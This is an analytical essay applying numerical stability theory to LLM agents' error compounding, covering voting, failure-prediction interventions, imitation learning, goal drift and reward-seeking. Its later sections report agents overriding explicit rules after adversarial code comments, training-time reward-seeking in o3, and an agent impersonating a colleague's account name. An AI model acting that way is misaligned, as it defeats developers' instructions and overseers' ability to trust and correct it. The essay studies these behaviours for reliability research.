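|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

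The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), which is only slightly more than k when p is near 1. With p = 0.999, requiring a lead of one more vote allows a task about 1,000 times longer at the same reliability. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

Voting reduces the one-step error ε and leaves the amplification factor unchanged. If a wrong move won a vote, no later part of the system would check for it. Data assimilation, by contrast, works even though the model makes an error at every step. Here, voting made ε so small that no error occurred in a million steps.

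The arithmetic assumes that the votes are independent and that the correct answer wins more than half of them at every step, not just on average. Suppose a particular position misleads the model so that only 40 percent of its answers are correct. With k = 3, the correct answer wins 23 percent of the time, and with k = 10 it wins less than 2 percent of the time, so more votes make the result worse. If even one step in 100,000 were like this, success on the full puzzle would be very unlikely.

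In practice, the errors were nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 steps twice, no step was wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected from independent errors, and one step needed 18 rounds. To reduce shared errors, the software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Very long answers were wrong around 10 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for short ones.

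The task also has to split into small steps whose answers software can compare. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves and p were 0.99, two calls would rarely agree on the full sequence, and the formula implies a cost more than 10,000 times higher. The Towers of Hanoi splits perfectly, and the prompt contained the strategy. Fixing a bug in a large program is harder to split, because much of the work is finding the right steps. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying long numbers with a version that also votes on how to split the problem.

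### When a correction does harm

Even an accurate check can make an agent worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64 percent correctly without interventions and 35 to 39 percent with them. The interventions barely affected GLM-4.7.

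The reason is that an intervention can rescue a failing run but can also spoil a good one. Let p now be the failure rate without interventions, r the share of failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89 percent of the time, with r about 12 percent and d about 56 percent. The threshold was 82 percent, so interventions should have helped by about 4.5 points. On the full set of tasks, the best significant gain was 2.8 points. An agent that failed only half the time would have lost 22 points with the same r and d.

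Some of the apparent rescues and disruptions are probably due to chance, since an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time without any intervention. But MiniMax's loss was far larger than the variation between its ordinary runs, so chance doesn't explain it. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor of failure would add only 4 to 8 points, because the agents responded so poorly to correction.

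False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 1 percent of steps are wrong, and a check flags 95 percent of the wrong steps and 5 percent of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, it would raise about ten true alarms and 50 false ones. A check that runs at every step therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, or the agent must be able to dismiss mistaken warnings.

The text of a correction can also distract the agent. Vasudev and colleagues tested three models on HotPotQA, and all three scored lower when a warning was added than when the action was undone. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, found that keeping every failed run and the lessons written from it would exceed their model's context limit more than tenfold. Making three independent attempts with no added text raised the share of GAIA tasks solved at least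 once by 10.9 percentage points over a single attempt, but someone or something still has to identify the successful attempt.

Restoring an agent cannot undo some of its actions. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to get a file location from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have restored the account name. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which restored agents repeated payments they had already made. For actions like these, the check has to come first, as it does in voting.

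## Where the comparison fails

People rarely spell out the case for treating an agent's mistakes like a solver's errors. Written as an argument, it needs at least five premises:

1. Nearby states have nearby futures.
2. Errors are small and frequent.
3. A task has one correct trajectory.
4. Every step applies the same rule to the whole state.
5. Errors have no aim.

None of the five holds for language agents as stated, though some can be repaired. Emulators don't satisfy all five either, because even a good emulator of a chaotic system departs from the correct trajectory, and many emulators are biased. If all five held, an agent with an amplification factor below 1 would stay close to the right course for as long as it ran, and making agents reliable would mostly mean lowering that factor.

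### Nearby states and nearby futures

A step has a Jacobian only if a small enough change in its input makes a small change in its output. An agent's states and actions are mostly text, which has no small changes in this sense. For example, the command `rm -r old*` deletes everything whose name begins with "old", but with a space before the asterisk, it deletes almost everything in the folder. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how such a difference can start inside the model. Two runs are identical until random sampling picks different tokens, which changes a database query, then its result, and then everything that depends on that result.

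In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Runs with the same settings often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Results varied even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and repeated runs should in theory be identical.

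One way to preserve the premise is to use coarser states, such as "bug located" or "tests passing", so that differences in wording no longer count. Another is to track the probabilities of actions, since a one percent rise in the chance of deleting a folder is a small change even though deleting it is a large one.

If an agent's state is described by a probability distribution, error can be measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any one event. This distance cannot grow when both distributions go through the same random step, so by this measure an agent's amplification factor is never above 1 and exponential growth is impossible. But the agent is no safer than before, because the measure ignores how bad an event is. If two agents' files differ by a single comma, the distance between their states is already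 1, the maximum, just as it would be if one of them had lost its database.

### Copying an expert with words and with movements

The theory of imitation learning gives a precise version of this difference between discrete and continuous choices. In the older analysis, the cost of copying an expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on length at all if the total score for a run is at most R, however long the run is. Their other assumptions stay the same: a consistent expert that the learner can represent exactly, one network for all steps, and the logarithmic loss. After training on n complete expert runs, the learner's average score then falls short of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

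8R·ln(2M/δ)/n

where M is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) available to the learner. For a task that is simply passed or failed, R = 1. With a million policies, 10,000 expert runs and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 1.4 percentage points, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice anywhere in a run, rather than at a single step. Until the first departure, the two go through the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's runs are therefore enough to estimate it, and covariate shift does no harm. The loss from a departure is at most R, so the bound is the same whether or not errors grow afterwards.

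The bound does grow with length under other assumptions. If the agent can earn one point per step, R equals the number of steps and the bound grows linearly. If the learner also has separate parameters for each step, ln M grows with length too, and the bound grows quadratically.

The argument works only if the learner can match the expert exactly. A language model can do that by choosing the same token, but a robot that should turn its arm by 31.7 degrees will turn it by 31.69 or 31.72. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n examples with an error of about 1/n and still have no chance of matching it exactly. By Foster and colleagues' measure, such a learner departs from the expert immediately, so their bound is useless.

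Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's small errors in imitating an expert can grow exponentially even if the physical system is very stable. The effect of any disturbance to the system dies out exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. The learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't practise on it or ask the expert for more help. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness must be the same in every state. For some problems of this kind, the error in use over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable in training, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

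A simpler example shows how a stable system can become unstable in the wrong hands. Let x be a robot's deviation from its path and u its correction:

x(n+1) = 0.5x(n) + b·u(n)

Here b is either 1 or −1. With no correction, the deviation halves at every step. An expert who knows b uses u = −0.8b·x, which multiplies the deviation by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 at each step. A learner that has the sign of b wrong multiplies it by 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so its deviation grows. If the expert never left the path during the demonstrations, x was always zero and the learner cannot infer the sign from the data. In this example, the learner could avoid this growth by doing nothing. The full proof uses more dimensions so that doing nothing would contradict what the expert did in the demonstrations.

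The result describes a worst case, which the learner can avoid by committing to several actions at a time, using a diffusion model to choose them, or learning from demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. If the learned policy keeps the system stable, its error in use stays within a fixed multiple of its training error, and that multiple contains the familiar factor 1/(1 − a). In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of a hard case, an ordinary copy of the expert eventually had a larger error than random movements. But in Foster and colleagues' tests on a walking robot, which also had continuous actions, the copy of the expert did no worse on longer tasks.

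The first premise is false for agents that act through text, and the discrete theory describes them better. Under that theory, the main reason to expect their errors to grow exponentially no longer applies. Errors could still grow exponentially in agents that control motors or other continuous quantities.

### Rare errors with large effects

A weather emulator makes a small error at every step, whereas an agent may take 50 harmless steps and then refund the wrong customer. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) divides agents' actions on the customer-service test τ-bench into those that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only gather information. Actions that change something made up 14 to 18 percent of the steps. For each kind, the paper estimates how much each extra or missing action, relative to a successful reference run, multiplies the odds of success.

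| Model and test | State-changing action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

If Claude Sonnet 4 has an 80 percent chance of completing an airline task, one extra or missing state-changing action lowers that chance to 14 percent, while one extra or missing search lowers it only to 76 percent.

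Part of this contrast arises because τ-bench grades a run largely by the final state of the database, so a wrong number of changes leads to failure almost by definition. The comparison also counts actions without checking which ones they were, so an agent that cancelled the wrong booking would show no difference. Still, real customers also care mainly about what happened to their bookings.

The recursion can describe the average size of rare errors, but that average is not very useful because agents that fail in very different ways can have the same one. If one agent does one unit of damage at every step, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance at every step of doing 1,000 units, the average damage after 100 steps is 100 units for both. But about 90 percent of the second agent's runs have no damage at all, and the others have at least 1,000 units.

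The two agents also need different remedies. The first needs a remedy that works at every step, such as better damping, while for the second it makes more sense to check the few dangerous actions before they happen. Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard asks the user to confirm each state-changing action, reminds the model of the rules beforehand and removes old material from the context. It interrupts the user about once in six turns. With the safeguard, Qwen3-Thinking's score rose by 11 percent on Retail and by 7 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The confirmations also give the agent new information from the user, so the gain doesn't come only from greater care.

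The coding-agent benchmark *SABER* (2026), unrelated to the other *SABER*, evaluates both an agent's actions and the state in which it leaves a project. Its results show that an agent can refuse unsafe requests and still fail to plan safely or preserve the project.

The second premise is wrong for much of the work people want agents to do, though it is roughly right for tasks like the running sum, where every step is alike.

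### Many correct runs

An emulator's forecast can be checked against the one real atmosphere, at least until chaos makes even a good forecast diverge from it. But a programmer can fix the same bug in many ways, and two agents can read different files in a different order and both succeed. Comparing an agent's run with a single reference run, as Cuadron and colleagues do, is therefore a doubtful measure of error. They also found mistakes in τ-bench's reference solutions, one of which exchanged an item for the identical item, against the shop's rules.

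Divergence and failure are only weakly connected in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. The researchers report how often an agent solves a task at least once in five attempts and how often it solves the task all five times. We can use these figures to calculate how many tasks had the same result every time.

| Agent | Solved five times out of five | Failed all five times | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
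| Devstral-2 | 49.1% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 15.5% | 47.1% | 37.4% |

Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of tasks on average, and 73 percent of tasks had the same result in all five attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, only about 11 percent would have. The runs took different paths almost from the start, but for most tasks this made no difference to the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues stress the variation, and they are right that chance matters a great deal for the 27 percent of tasks with mixed results.

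Randomness in sampling can improve an agent's success rate. In one of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Devstral-2 did equally well at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.

This is probably the easiest of the five premises to repair. Because of chaos, people who build emulators already have to judge long runs by their statistics. For agents, the equivalent is Zhang and colleagues' measure of distance from a set of acceptable states. That set is fairly easy to define for a database, because many sequences of actions lead to the same final entries, but there is no such list of acceptable results for a research report or a large program.

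### Summaries, memory and hidden state

The rule an agent follows can change from step to step, even though a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed during a run. This is because the harness controls what the model receives, and it may summarise the history, drop parts of it or retrieve old notes. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether information survives from one step or session to another. A harness can complete a long task with a short context by discarding material between steps, at some risk to correctness.

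Suppose an agent runs half of a program's tests and writes "all tests passed". While the test output is still in the context, the agent can notice the mistake. If a summary keeps the sentence and drops the output, the mistake becomes much harder to find, even though it is no larger than before. Repeated summaries also make it more likely that information is lost. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of preserving an important fact, the fact has about a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 summaries.

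The wide definition of an agent's state, which covers everything that affects the run, makes the rule fixed again. This is a good answer mathematically, but the state then includes the agent's users and any websites it visits, so nobody can start two runs from slightly different versions of it.

The agent sees only part of this larger state, which limits how well it can correct itself. In data assimilation, if an error doesn't affect the observed variables, no choice of K removes it directly. It disappears only if the system damps it or if it spreads to an observed variable. Similarly, an agent can't repair an error in a file that it never opens and no test covers.

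There is little evidence about how much summaries affect error growth. Bjarnason and colleagues used only harnesses that keep the full history, and left compaction to future work. Testing the summaries separately from the agent's work between them would not be enough, because two kinds of step that each remove errors when repeated can amplify them when alternated. The fourth premise is a fair approximation for work within one context, but much less so for a run that lasts days.

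### Errors with a direction

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its given goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told agents to manage a simulated stock portfolio while keeping carbon emissions low. In the harder tests, the agent first had to pursue profit and then return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents usually drifted more through inaction than through action, as they failed to sell the profitable, polluting stocks they had bought earlier.

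To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long block of one repeated token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. Agents therefore seem to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as in self-conditioning, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

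The models in that study date from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure to change goals. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In terms of stability theory, the newer models make almost no new errors of this kind, but some of them don't damp an existing one. An ordinary run would not reveal this because it doesn't start with an error.

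The theory is less helpful for predicting the direction in which agents drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then placed comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of its ten runs at first and in all of them by the ninth of 12 tasks. With the values swapped, it mostly kept to the rule. Random errors would have gone in both directions. Some people may prefer the more secure code, but the agent was overriding an explicit instruction, and anyone who can edit the comments could exploit this tendency.

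Training can also give errors a direction. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader will reward, even if its developers want something else. Graders usually reward what developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish such a model from one that does what its developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

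| Version of o3 during training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The influence of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests, so the figures don't describe the model that people used. But they show that the direction of a model's errors can come from training itself. *Physics of RL* offers a possible reason. In its simple mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out over habits that each work in only some environments.

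### A stable agent with the wrong goal

A travel agent run by a language model might be meant to book the best flight for each customer but instead aim for the one with the highest commission. It always books that flight, even when problems arise along the way. If a search fails, it tries another site. If a misleading message sends it to the wrong airline, it detects the mistake and goes back. It also writes good notes and keeps track of its task after its context has been summarised.

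A single number is enough to describe it. Let the intended goal be 0 and the agent's actual goal be g. At every step, the agent halves its distance from g:

x(n+1) = g + 0.5·(x(n) − g)

The amplification factor is 0.5, so disturbances soon die out and two copies that start far apart converge. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and no run ever diverges. The system passes every numerical test of stability, but it always ends at the wrong place, g. Lowering the factor would only get the agent to g sooner, and training it to recover from mistakes would make it better at reaching g. Pangu-Weather showed a mild form of this problem when it settled into a stable but frozen climate.

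The term for this fault in numerical analysis is inconsistency. The correct rule would be 0.5x(n), so the agent makes an error of 0.5g at every step. These errors add up to 0.5g/(1 − 0.5) = g. A tester who knew the correct step could find the fault at once.

But a reward-seeking agent could pass that test too. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, each of the agent's steps may be correct and its one-step error zero. The error appears only when the agent believes that the grader rewards something else, so Højmark and colleagues had to change the model's beliefs to measure it. A numerical solver's one-step error doesn't depend on any such belief. I see no way to repair the fifth premise within stability theory, because that theory compares a system's runs with each other and takes the correct rule as given.

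### Separating random from systematic failure

How much this matters depends on how often agents fail systematically and how often they fail at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled many answers or runs for each task and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average result, and variance measures how much individual results differ from that average. For coding tasks, each unit test was scored 1 if the program passed and 0 if it failed. If an agent passes a test in 70 percent of its runs, the average squared error is 0.3. Squared bias accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of this, and variance accounts for the other 0.21, or 70 percent of the error.

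Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same task, even though the success rates were similar. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models. The researchers expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

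Splitting error into bias and variance can show whether an agent's failures repeat but not why, so bias in this sense is not the same as having a goal. An agent that fails a test in every run counts as completely biased, even if it fails for a different reason each time. If an agent pursued a hidden goal in half of its runs, some of its error would count as variance.

The comparison does help predict what different remedies can do. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Voting has the same limit, because agents that share a wrong goal would vote for it.

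Hägele and colleagues believe the goals in their tasks were well specified, but they worry that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Better damping could make such bias more visible. Suppose variance accounts for 9 units of an agent's error and bias for 1. If damping cuts the variance to 0.9 and leaves the bias unchanged, the total error falls from 10 to 1.9, but bias's share of it rises from a tenth to more than half.
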